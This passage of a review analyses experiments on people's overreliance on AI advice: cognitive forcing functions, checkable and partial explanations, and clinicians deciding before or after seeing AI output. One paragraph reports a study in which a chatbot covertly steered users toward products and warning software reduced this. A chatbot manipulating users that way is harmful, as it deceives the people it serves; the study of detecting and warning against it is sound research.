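| Explanation | Recommendation and explanation appeared immediately |
| Uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's percentage confidence when it was unsure |
| On demand | Participants clicked a button to see the recommendation and explanation |
| Update | Participants decided alone, then saw the AI's help and could change their answer |
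| Wait | The AI's help appeared after a 30-second message that it was processing the image |

The explanation and uncertainty designs are simple explainable AI, and the other three designs with AI are cognitive forcing functions. The researchers hoped that people who asked for advice would engage with it more, and that people who had already decided would be curious about why the AI disagreed. During the 30-second wait, participants could form their own idea of the answer and then check the explanation against it.

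Each participant answered twelve scored questions with each of two designs and rated each design after using it. The AI was wrong on three of each set of twelve. The researchers recruited 260 American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each batch. They dropped 49 people who, on more than 55% of the questions, had tried to remove an ingredient that was not on the plate. They dropped another 12 who had used only exploratory designs, leaving 199 participants. They did not report on three of the exploratory designs they tested.

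### Catching the AI's errors

The table combines the two simple designs into one group and the three forcing designs into another, as the researchers did in their main analysis. The people without AI judged the same meals, so their results show how well people did when no recommendation could mislead them.

| | No AI | Simple explainable AI | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All meals** | | | |
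| Found the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Whole answer correct | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| **Meals where the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Found the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient (overreliance) | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose a different wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| Whole answer correct | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people with forcing functions found the right ingredient more than three times as often as people with simple designs, and they overrelied on the AI less. Both differences were statistically significant. But they still did far worse than people with no AI, who outperformed users of the simple designs by 41 percentage points. Forcing functions closed 19 points of that gap.

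Forcing reduced overreliance when measured by people's choice of ingredient to remove. If overreliance means copying both of the AI's choices, the rates were 30% with simple designs and 26% with forcing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This stricter definition misses people who accepted the AI's mistake about which ingredient to remove but picked their own replacement, so the first definition seems better here.

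Buçinca and colleagues had also predicted that forcing would improve performance across all the meals, but it did not. The 19-point gain on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong should have raised the overall rate of finding the right ingredient by nearly 5 points, but the rate rose by only 1. Calculating back from the rounded averages, when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% with simple designs. This 5-point loss may be chance. If it is real, forcing made people reject some good advice along with the bad, and whether it helps overall depends on how often the AI errs and how harmful its errors are. A participant who accepted every recommendation would have removed the right ingredient 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups did.

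The researchers suggest that a proxy task may act as a strong forcing function. If so, it will make people look better at spotting errors than they would be with an ordinary interface.

### Average ratings

The table gives the average ratings on the five-point scale.

| | No AI | Simple explainable AI | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would like to use the system frequently (preference) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
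| Trust the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Complexity was the only rating that differed significantly between forcing and simple designs, and even with forcing it averaged just below the neutral point of 3. Trust and preference were lower with forcing, as the researchers had expected, but these differences could be due to chance. The difference in trust was 0.19 points, with a margin of error of about 0.22, so the true difference could be zero or as much as 0.4. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that people trust the two kinds of design equally.

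People found the task no more difficult with forcing than without it. This counts against the idea that people resent forcing functions because of the extra effort. It also doesn't support the suggestion in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that forcing may lower overreliance by making the task harder, although one rating of how difficult the task felt is a crude test of that.

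Most participants never used both a forcing design and a simple one. If every pairing of designs was equally likely, only about 36 of the 199 did. "Preference" here means how much people wanted to use the design they had just tried, rather than which of the two approaches they liked better.

Buçinca and colleagues found that, on average, forcing functions as a group reduced overreliance and people found them more complex. Their abstract makes a stronger claim, that people gave "the least favorable subjective ratings" to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Supporting that claim would require ranking the individual designs on both overreliance and ratings, but the three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, and neither did the two simple ones. The analysis of wrong advice covered 663 decisions, from 221 sessions with three wrong recommendations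 each. That is about 44 sessions for each of the five designs with AI, so two designs would have had to differ by roughly 0.4 points in trust for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

### The correlations behind the trade-off

The evidence for a trade-off involving trust and preference is correlational. Buçinca and colleagues had predicted that the more acceptable people found an interface, the worse they would do when the AI was wrong. Performance in those cases was significantly and negatively correlated with both trust and preference. People who rated the task as more difficult were also better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

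The researchers do not specify in the paper's text whether each data point in these correlations is a person, a design, or one person's session with one design. A session is most likely, because participants gave each rating once per session. Design averages are unlikely, because only five designs could be rated for trust, and a correlation across five points would have to reach about 0.88 to be significant. If the unit is a session, the correlations show that people who gave higher ratings tended to catch fewer errors, but not that people gave lower ratings to the designs that helped them catch more.

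The correlation between difficulty and catching errors is hard to explain by differences between the forcing and simple designs, because average difficulty was almost the same for both. Perhaps people who worked harder caught more errors, whichever design they had. People without AI found the task hardest and did best on the meals where the AI would have been wrong, so their sessions could also produce the correlation if the researchers included them. Those sessions also had the lowest preference ratings, so they could account for part of the correlation with preference. They cannot affect the correlation with trust, because participants without AI had no suggestions to trust.

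Preference was also negatively correlated with finding the right ingredient when the AI was right. Forcing cannot easily explain this, because if anything it lowered both preference and performance on good advice, which would make the correlation more positive. The cause looks more like a difference between people, such as less careful participants giving more generous ratings.

People who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept its suggestion when it recommended the wrong ingredient, but no more likely to accept it when it recommended the right one. For a designer, high trust is therefore not evidence that users are benefiting more from good advice, and it may mean they are accepting bad advice.

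### People who enjoy thinking

Participants also answered four questions measuring Need for Cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The researchers split them at the median score.

| | High: simple | High: forcing | Low: simple | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Preference | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |
| Complexity | 2.64 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 3.11 |
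| Overreliance | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |

Trust and preference were significantly lower with forcing only among people high in Need for Cognition, which is surprising because these people enjoy thinking. Perhaps they dislike having no choice about when to think, but they evidently needed the prompt, since they followed 77% of the wrong recommendations when they used simple designs. The evidence for this pattern is modest, because the *p*-values were 0.02 for trust and 0.03 for preference among eight such comparisons, and the researchers tested the high and low groups separately without testing whether they differed. They also conclude that forcing mostly benefits people high in Need for Cognition, which could widen an existing advantage. That is clearer for the whole answer, where the high group gained 9 points on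 wrong advice and the low group gained 3, than for finding the right ingredient, where they gained 21 and 17 points.

### How later authors describe the result

After using a forcing function, people on average leaned towards agreeing that they would like to use the system frequently. The average preference rating was 3.62, closer to "agree" than to neutral, and well above the rating for working without AI. Some later authors describe the ratings as much worse than they were. In the Communications of the ACM magazine article *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the journalist Chris Edwards reports, attributing the point to Buçinca, that participants "disliked" the interventions.

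Edwards also describes the forcing functions as a checklist or a timer that stops people from answering too quickly. Doctors use checklists for this purpose, but the experiment had none. Its 30-second wait delayed the AI's advice, not the participant's answer.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, write that Buçinca and colleagues had people consider why the AI might be wrong, but none of the six designs asked them to. Ghosh and colleagues also write that people often found the most effective designs "frustrating, complex, or cumbersome", but no rating item asked about frustration. They add that stricter forcing improved the quality of decisions, which is true when the AI was wrong but not overall. These mistakes don't affect their own experiment, which tested forcing functions on AI-written plans, but a reader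 who relied on their summary would believe in a stronger trade-off than the 2021 data support.

Other authors cite the experiment only for its effect on overreliance, which is the safer use of it. Welzel and Vincent (2026) list forcing functions among the interventions that have had some success in reducing overreliance. In the abstract of the doctoral dissertation *Worker-Centric AI for Decision Support* (2025), Buçinca reports that forcing functions significantly reduce overreliance and does not mention lower ratings.

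### Whether interrupting people is enough

In a 2022 post on a statistics blog, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman questioned how much researchers learn from forcing functions. Hullman had noticed similar results in research on misinformation and computer security, and was disappointed that "all you have to do is interrupt people". Hullman conceded that this reaction was partly unfair, because an easy solution makes a problem look trivial in hindsight and computer scientists learn to value technical cleverness.

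Hullman's more serious objection is that such results offer little guidance on what to try next. If a brief interruption is enough to fix people's decisions, they were probably not deliberating, and researchers were wrong to assume that they were. A simple contrast between automatic and deliberate thinking also hides that people may be thoughtless for different reasons and react differently to the same interruption. Hullman suspects that the harder problems arise when people do think carefully but start from mistaken beliefs or intuitions.

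Hullman also presents much of the opposing case. Asking people to stop and think may help more than the alternatives, and if something so simple works, the field probably has easy gains left to find. If an interruption improved people's decisions, it is also better to recognise that than to credit a clever new explanation that came with it. Interruptions are less trivial than they sound, because people seldom interrupt themselves. One commenter recalled driving to work for 45 minutes and realising only in the parking lot that they had not been paying attention to anything.

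The discussion under the post also led to a proposal to use forcing functions as a baseline. The effect of a plain interruption estimates how much attention alone can achieve, and a more elaborate design should get credit only for what it adds. Someone testing a new style of explanation could compare it with an ordinary explanation that appears after a pause. If the new style did no better, its designers would have little reason to think that its content was what helped.

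The results on meals support Hullman's suspicion about where the harder problems lie. When the advice was wrong, people who were forced to think managed 27%, compared with 49% for people without AI. This suggests that lack of thought was not the only reason wrong advice misled people. The forcing may have been too weak to make everyone think, but in the update design, participants answered on their own before they saw any advice. Since the forcing designs did not differ significantly, some of those participants probably had the right ingredient and gave it up.

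*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), a later paper by Buçinca and other researchers, suggests how this can happen. In its experiment, some participants decided first and then saw an explanation of why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They overrelied on the AI about as much as participants who got an ordinary explanation of its choice. The researchers suggest that the explanations were more persuasive because they addressed the participant's own decision, which may have weakened the benefit of deciding first. So making people think before they see advice may not protect them if they then see a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer.

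### Related experiments and the lack of a replication

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the 2021 experiment. Related experiments give mixed results on whether forcing people to think first reduces overreliance. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), both with and without time pressure, people overrelied less when the AI's advice came after their own first decision than when they received a mixed form of assistance. Without time pressure, accuracy was similar across all the forms of AI assistance, so less overreliance did not make people more accurate overall, as in the meal experiment.

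Forcing worked less well in a clinical setting. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric violence risk. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in Need for Cognition, meaning those who do not enjoy thinking. Together with the meal results, this is some reason to worry that forcing helps these people least.

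The lack of a direct replication is normal for this field. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Jason Collins (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of the papers he had read made their data openly available. When he emailed researchers for data and materials, about 20% sent them within a day, and most of the others never replied. Many experiments also depend on custom software, which makes them expensive to repeat. Collins recommends giving any single result little weight until independent teams have confirmed it in preregistered experiments, in which researchers commit to their analysis in advance.

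A replication would be most useful for the ratings, because the original experiment was too small to give a clear answer about them. If forcing lowers trust by 0.19 points, the same experiment would need roughly 550 participants, nearly three times as many as the original, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. It would probably need fewer if every participant used both a forcing design and a simple one, and the researchers could then ask people directly which they preferred.

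## Explanations that are easy to check or left incomplete

Forcing functions protect people from wrong advice by giving them more to do. If people overrely on advice because checking it takes too much effort, a designer could instead make checking easier, and users would have little reason to rate the safer interface lower. But an explanation can make advice more convincing without making it easier to check.

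### Explanations that make advice more convincing

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations on 1,626 people. Some judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and others answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people (84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions). In many earlier experiments, including the one on nutrition, the AI was far more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people agree with it more also raised their scores.

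About 100 people used each design. The basic design showed the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. The others added an explanation, either highlighted words or sentences in a review or a short argument for an LSAT answer. Some explained only the recommended answer, and some also gave reasons for the runner-up. An adaptive design mentioned the runner-up only when the AI was unsure.

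On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% with the basic design and 88% when the AI also explained its recommended answer. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over the basic design on any task. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, the same explanation improved performance by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes there and learned to rely on it less.

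People nevertheless thought better of the AI when it came with the best explanations. The table compares the basic design with an adaptive design that used explanations prepared by one of the researchers.

| Found the AI's help useful | Basic design | Adaptive, human-prepared explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 57% | 70% |
| Book reviews | 49% | 65% |
| Logic questions | 45% | 63% |

With about 100 people per group, each difference has a margin of error of 13 or 14 points. The researchers looked at these ratings only after the experiment and did not test them for significance, and most of the other explanations scored little better than the basic design. Still, all three differences are in the same direction, and none came with a significant gain in accuracy. Similarly, people believed that what-if analysis helped them, but their results did not show a benefit.

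Still, participants may have been right that the explanations helped them. Of those who judged reviews and mentioned using the explanations, about three in ten said the highlighting let them read faster. Bansal and colleagues compared the designs only on accuracy, so an explanation that saved time could have deserved its higher rating.

### The effort of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations like these fail because checking them takes about as much work as doing the task alone. Someone checking an argument for an LSAT answer still has to read the passage, and someone shown a list of ingredients, as in the nutrition experiment, still has to estimate what each one contributes. Accepting the AI's answer takes almost no effort, so many people do that. On this account, people choose to overrely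 on the AI by weighing effort against reward, often unconsciously, so overreliance should change when the effort or the reward does.

A simple formula makes the account more precise. Let *q* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *d* the chance that checking a wrong answer leads the person to the right one, *B* the value of a right answer, and *c* the effort of checking, in the same units as *B*. Checking is worthwhile when

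*qdB* > *c*.

An explanation can encourage checking by lowering *c* or raising *d*, and higher stakes encourage it by raising *B*. A more accurate AI has a smaller *q*, which makes checking less worthwhile. People do not know these quantities exactly, so they act on their estimates. An explanation that merely makes the AI seem more competent lowers their estimate of *q*, so they check less.

### Finding the way out of a maze

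The researchers used mazes so that they could vary the effort of checking. Each maze had a starting point and four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Easy mazes were 10 squares by 10, medium ones 25 by 25, and hard ones 50 by 50.

One explanation drew the AI's path on the maze. Another gave the same path in words beside the maze ("left, up, right, up"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. Unlike most explanations, these let a person who followed the path to the end tell for certain whether to accept the recommendation.

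Participants first practised with feedback on whether their answers were right, then took the test without it. In the first two studies, those who did easy and medium mazes saw 30, and the AI got six of them wrong. Those who did hard mazes saw 15, because hard mazes took longer.

In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw the drawn path and the other half saw only the recommendation. The second study compared 170 new participants, who saw the written path, with the drawn-path group from the first. The two studies are therefore not fully independent, and an unusual drawn-path group would have affected both.

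| Effect on overreliance | Easy mazes | Medium mazes | Hard mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn path, compared with no explanation | No clear difference | No clear difference | Lower |
| Drawn path, compared with written path | – | Lower | Lower |
| Written path, compared with no explanation | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The drawn path made little difference on easy mazes, which people could solve at a glance. On hard mazes, it let people quickly check whether the path crossed a wall instead of doing a long search for the route. The researchers estimated this effect at 1.74, with a plausible range from 0.89 to 2.76. If these figures are log odds, as their scale suggests, the drawn path cut the odds of accepting a wrong recommendation by a factor of about 6, with a plausible range from about 2 to 16.

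In an unplanned analysis, people shown the drawn path also got more of the hard mazes right overall. In the meal experiment, by contrast, forcing functions reduced overreliance but left overall accuracy about the same.

A third, exploratory study tested how far overreliance could fall. On hard mazes, 16 people saw a path that stopped where it hit a wall, and 15 saw a path that turned blue after crossing one. Nobody in the blue-path group accepted a wrong recommendation. But each person saw only three, and 45 decisions are too few to show that the rate would stay at zero. Real systems could also seldom offer this kind of help, because software that can detect an illegal step could reject the answer before anyone sees it. Still, the result suggests that people readily reject the AI's advice when its mistake is obvious.

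In the fourth study, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other. They overrelied on the AI less when the bonus was larger. The AI was wrong on 4 of the 16 mazes, so if checking always revealed an error and led to the right exit, it would earn a person an average of 0.25 cents per maze with the small bonus and 12.5 cents with the large one. With so little to gain from the small bonus, it is not surprising that people did not trace their way through a 50-by-50 maze.

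Many experiments on AI advice pay participants a flat fee or a small bonus, so they may overstate how often people would follow wrong advice when more was at stake. But higher stakes do not guarantee more checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who had no time to read explanations for individual patients and instead asked for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

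The drawn path also lowered overreliance in the fourth study, which had new participants, and this is good evidence that the first result was not a fluke. It is less clear how well the account applies to ordinary work. Before turning to mazes, the researchers had begun two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages and the AI highlighted its answer in the text. The effects looked small, and the researchers stopped both studies early. They suspect that their hard version, with five paragraphs instead of one, was not harder because people could skim for key words. That is plausible, but the main support for the account still comes from a task the researchers adopted after the effects in a more ordinary one looked small.

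### What people would give up for an explanation

The fifth study measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's recommendation, for 100 credits, and solving it with an explanation as well, for fewer credits. The offer for solving with an explanation started at 50 credits and changed after each of five choices, rising if the person turned the explanation down. If someone's offer ended at 70 credits, the researchers inferred that they valued the explanation at 30 credits, the amount they would give up to have it.

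Half of the 76 participants used the drawn path on easy and medium mazes, and the other half used the drawn and written paths on medium mazes. People valued the drawn path about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones. On medium mazes, they valued it about 19 credits more than the written path. Nineteen credits were worth only about two cents, but people were giving up money, which they don't do when they rate their satisfaction.

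The exact figures may be unreliable. Under the formula printed in the paper, someone who accepts the explanation for 50 credits and then for 25 is next offered 37.5, even though they have just accepted less. If the experiment used that formula, the offers did not converge properly on each person's true valuation. The comparisons are probably more reliable than the absolute values, because the same procedure applied to both sides.

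People preferred the drawn path to the written one and also performed better with it. On medium mazes, they gave up more credits for the drawn path, and in the second study, people who saw it followed fewer wrong recommendations. A designer who let users choose would have ended up with the safer explanation.

The researchers conclude that people place more value on the explanations that reduce overreliance most, but only one of their two comparisons supports this. In the comparison between easy and medium mazes, people valued the drawn path more on medium mazes, even though it had not clearly reduced overreliance there. It had clearly done so only on hard mazes, which the valuation study did not include. People may simply have been paying to save effort on the medium mazes.

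Participants in these studies also answered six questions about trust, such as whether they could depend on the AI, but the paper reports no results for these questions. The agreement is therefore about what people would give up for an explanation, and trust could have changed differently. People who easily catch an error have also seen the AI fail, which might lower their trust in it even as they come to value its explanations.

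### Leaving part of the explanation out

A designer might withhold part of an AI's explanation so that people have to think through the rest. De Jong and colleagues tested this idea in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). In their first study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a weighted graph, a network of points joined by lines, each labeled with a number such as a distance. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short pieces of text. The AI always suggested a solution, with no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

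Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. A reader could easily expect the opposite from the title. *AI Watchdog* cites the experiment in its review of earlier work and also describes partial solutions as less effective than complete ones.

This ranking helps distinguish between two accounts of why partial explanations help. If they worked mainly by making people think, they should have done better than full explanations, which leave people less to work out. The result fits more easily with the account that explanations help by reducing the effort of checking, since a partial explanation makes checking somewhat easier than no explanation does, and a full one makes it easier still.

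Suppose an AI recommends a route from A to F and gives its length as 14. A full explanation lists the steps as A to B (5), B to D (4) and D to F (5). Anyone can compare these numbers with the graph and see the error if the line from D to F is actually marked 7. A partial explanation shows only the step from A to B, so users have to work out the remaining steps before they can check the total. Some will do that and catch the error, but others will give up and accept the answer.

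In this example, the full explanation lets the user confirm that a route of length 14 exists, but not that it is the shortest. A route through C might have a length of 12, and the user could discover that only by searching. In the mazes, the drawn path left no such doubt. How well an explanation protects people from the AI's errors therefore depends on which errors the AI makes as well as on how much of its reasoning it shows. If most of the errors were overlooked shorter routes, a complete list of steps could look thorough and give people false confidence.

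De Jong and colleagues suggest using partial explanations in areas such as medical diagnosis, where overreliance is especially dangerous. Their results support this mainly when a full explanation is unavailable or when people would accept it without reading it. If a full explanation protects people better, designers have no reason to withhold part of it, whichever version users prefer.

Experiments have produced conflicting results about who benefits from explanations. De Jong and colleagues found that people high in Need for Cognition gained more from them, while Vasconcelos and colleagues, in an exploratory analysis of the medium mazes, found that such people gained less. Cau and Spano (2025) report that when the AI's answer was wrong and its confidence was low, explanations of individual predictions reduced overreliance among people low in Need for Cognition and increased it among people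 high in it. These results give designers little basis for choosing explanations according to users' personalities.

### Why easier checking can improve both outcomes

When the AI only recommends an exit from a hard maze, people have to solve the maze to check the answer. This takes so much effort that many accept it without checking. When the AI also draws its path, people need only look for a place where the path crosses a wall, so more of them check. This check is conclusive, so they reject the wrong exits and can accept the right ones with good reason. They also do less work than they would have done alone, which gives them reason to value the explanation. Because the drop in effort both improves their decisions and makes them value the explanation more, there is no trade-off between the two.

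If the AI draws only the first half of the path, the user has to find the rest, which is less work than solving the whole maze but more than tracing a finished line. More people will check the AI's answer than if it gave no explanation, so overreliance should fall. Their satisfaction is harder to predict. They have had more help than if they had solved the maze alone, but they may resent having to finish the path if they realise that the AI could have drawn all of it. A partial explanation can therefore lead to better decisions than no explanation without improving ratings.

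Explanations can save effort, and so raise ratings, without reducing errors. Highlighted phrases in a beer review let a reader reach a verdict sooner. But the reader still has to read the rest to find out whether the AI overlooked a complaint in the last sentence, so checking takes as long as before. This would explain why Bansal and colleagues found that people thought the AI more useful with explanations but were no more accurate.

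Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing functions make it take more effort to rely on the AI, for instance because people have to wait for its answer. Checking the advice is as hard as before, but it becomes more appealing when accepting the advice also takes effort. Unlike a drawn path, forcing functions increase the total work people do, which gives them a reason to rate the interface lower.

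An experiment on chatbots gives some further reason to doubt that protection has to take users much effort. In *AI Watchdog*, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them, for example towards a particular brand. People with no protection followed 71.7% of the recommendations that steered them, while people warned by separate software as it happened followed 53.7%. People who also had to write a response to the warning followed 63.0%, which was not clearly different from either figure, so the added effort brought no detectable benefit. People who received the simple warnings did not report significantly more awareness of the manipulation afterwards than people who received none, so a designer who relied only on these reports could have concluded that the warnings had no effect.

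## Clinical judgements made before or after seeing the AI's advice

The participants in the nutrition and meal experiments were mostly online workers with no training in the task and little to lose by getting it wrong. Clinicians have years of practice at judging cases without an AI, so they may react differently to its advice. Several experiments have compared clinicians who record their own judgement first, as in the update design of the meal experiment, with clinicians who see the AI's advice from the start. In the experiment with the most detailed ratings, clinicians who decided first found the AI less useful. But they had also used it very little, so their low ratings may have been fair.

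### Reading X-rays of dogs

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars, who had a median of nine years' experience. For each of 40 X-ray images of dogs, each radiologist marked 33 possible findings as present or absent and said whether they would want a colleague's second opinion. The AI gave a percentage confidence for every finding and flagged those at 60% or above with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw this information together with the image. The other eight first recorded their own complete reading, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's and could revise their answers.

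The researchers scored the readings against labels from 10 to 13 other radiologists, counting a finding as present if at least half of them had identified it. They had chosen images on which those radiologists often disagreed, so some readings scored as errors may be defensible. They therefore compared performance when the advice was right and when it was wrong only for the findings where they expected the least disagreement.

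| | Saw the AI at once | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearer findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearer findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which the AI was useful | 36% | 17% |
| AI improved my accuracy (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 3.1 |
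| AI improved my confidence (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| AI made me faster (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Would use a similar tool at work (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 3.2 |

With so few radiologists, most of these differences are uncertain. Fogliato and colleagues counted *p*-values below 0.1 as significant and used a one-sided test for agreement with the AI, both of which are more lenient than usual. Only the speed rating had a *p*-value as low as 0.05. The gap between the two groups in how often they found the AI useful grew from less than 10 points on the first five images to as much as 30 points on the last five, so a shorter trial could easily have missed it.

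The best evidence that early advice influenced the radiologists comes from findings near the 60% threshold. The AI's confidence differs little between a finding at 59% and one at 61%, but only the second gets a flag. If radiologists are much more likely to mark the second as present, the flag itself has probably influenced them. The researchers estimated this jump at 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the AI's advice at once and 11 for those who decided first. Those who decided first seldom changed their readings once the flags appeared, so most of their 11-point jump must have another cause. The 13-point difference is therefore a better estimate of the extra influence of early flags.

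*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. Clinical training evidently does not prevent this effect, although deferring more is harmful only when the advice is wrong.

### Losing good advice along with bad

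Each finding had only two possible answers, as in the nutrition task, so overreliance on the clearer findings was 38% among radiologists who saw the AI's advice at once and 34% among those who decided first. Underreliance was 4% and 6%, respectively. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, deciding first made the radiologists slightly less willing to accept the AI's advice, whether right or wrong, and hardly better at telling which it was. Those who saw the advice at once accepted right answers 58 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 60 points for those who decided first.

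This AI was right on 94% of all findings, so even a small increase in errors when its advice is right matters. At that rate, the figures for the clearer findings imply that, per 100 findings, deciding before seeing the advice would lose about 1.9 correct answers when the AI was right and gain about 0.2 when it was wrong. Deciding first would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did about eight times as much harm as rejecting a right one, or if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time.

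Overall accuracy is a poor measure of which group read the images better. Only about 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have been 93% accurate, higher than either group, while missing every problem. The share of marked findings that were actually present is more informative. It was 42% for radiologists who saw the AI's advice at once, 39% for those who decided first, and 52% for the AI's own flags. The difference between the two groups may also be due to chance, but it is not evidence that deciding first helped overall.

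Deciding before seeing the AI's advice also made little difference for the most urgent problems. When the AI flagged a finding that would need immediate care, radiologists marked it as present 67% of the time if they saw the advice at once and 65% if they decided first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into the urgent findings and paid less attention to the flags. They made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs confirmation. If the result holds up, experts may already be thinking hard about the cases where designers would most want them to.

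Deciding first may also have made radiologists less likely to ask for a second opinion. When they saw a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen the AI's advice immediately asked for one 11% of the time, while those who decided first did so 6% of the time. For urgent findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. A colleague can catch the radiologist's mistakes as well as the AI's, so asking less often would be a real drawback. But the estimates are rough, partly because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

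### What the low ratings were measuring

In this experiment, the radiologists who gave the AI lower ratings did slightly better when its advice was wrong, which fits the idea that people dislike designs that protect them. But their overall accuracy was slightly lower, so by that measure there was no gap between ratings and performance.

The low ratings for usefulness look reasonable given how the radiologists used the AI. Those who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing its output. Even when they disagreed with it, they changed their answer only about 5% of the time. The answers came from 320 readings (eight people reading 40 images each), so the AI can have changed at most 70 readings, or 22%. The radiologists called it useful on 17%. An AI can also help by confirming a diagnosis, but overall they seem to have judged accurately how little it helped them.

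The speed ratings are harder to interpret. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, yet those who decided first gave the AI much lower ratings for making them faster. They may not have misjudged the time, since they had already finished a reading when the AI's output appeared, so it could only add to their work. For the other group, the AI could save time on some findings and add time on others.

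Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists seldom revised their judgements because going back to a completed analysis takes effort, as returning to an interrupted task does. Distrust may also have contributed. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists who used an AI to detect bleeding in the brain, 51% said they trusted it when it agreed with their own interpretation, but only 3% said they did when it conflicted with their first impression. People with this attitude will get little from an AI that appears after they have made up their minds, because they discount it in the cases where it could correct them.

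Some distrust was justified in the dog study, because nearly half of the AI's flags were wrong. But the radiologists' own positive findings were wrong even more often, so they probably ignored some advice that would have helped. Their low ratings fairly reflect how little the AI helped them, but do not show that it could not have helped. A designer who took the ratings as a sign that the extra step was protecting people would keep a design in which experts almost never used the advice. Judging the AI itself by those ratings might lead the designer to discard a tool that was more accurate than its users.

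Fogliato and colleagues would rather keep the early advice and add safeguards. For example, radiologists could write down their reasons when they disagree with a confident AI about an urgent finding, or a second radiologist could review the case. This would limit the extra work to a few important disagreements. However, having to write down reasons would make the AI's advice harder to reject without making it harder to accept, so it might reduce underreliance while leaving radiologists just as likely to follow a wrong flag.

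### Physicians working with a language model

Clinicians who make a judgement before consulting the AI do not always ignore it or rate it poorly. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American physicians used a customised version of GPT-4 to help diagnose written cases based on real patients. They took part in sessions of up to five physicians, and each session was randomly assigned to one of two procedures. One group could use the AI from the start. The other group first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted their answers into the AI. The AI gave its own assessment and summarised where it agreed and disagreed with theirs, and the physicians then revised or kept their answers.

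Other physicians graded the answers without knowing which arm each answer came from. The 19-point scale covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27 | 43 |
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Enjoyed working with the tool | 96% | 98% |
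| Found the collaboration valuable | 100% | 95% |
| Would use it in their daily job | 96% | 95% |

The differences in score and time could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would most directly affect a patient, physicians who used the AI from the start scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who decided first (plausible range 1.1 to 16 points). This difference was statistically significant, but it was one of several secondary comparisons, so it is only moderate evidence that deciding first made these decisions worse.

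The ratings did not reflect this difference in performance, and there was no sign that physicians preferred the worse arrangement. Nearly all physicians in both arms were positive about the tool, which left little room for one arm to rate it higher. On enjoyment, agreement was 96% and 98%, with one physician in each arm not agreeing. A researcher also ran every session live, which may have encouraged polite answers.

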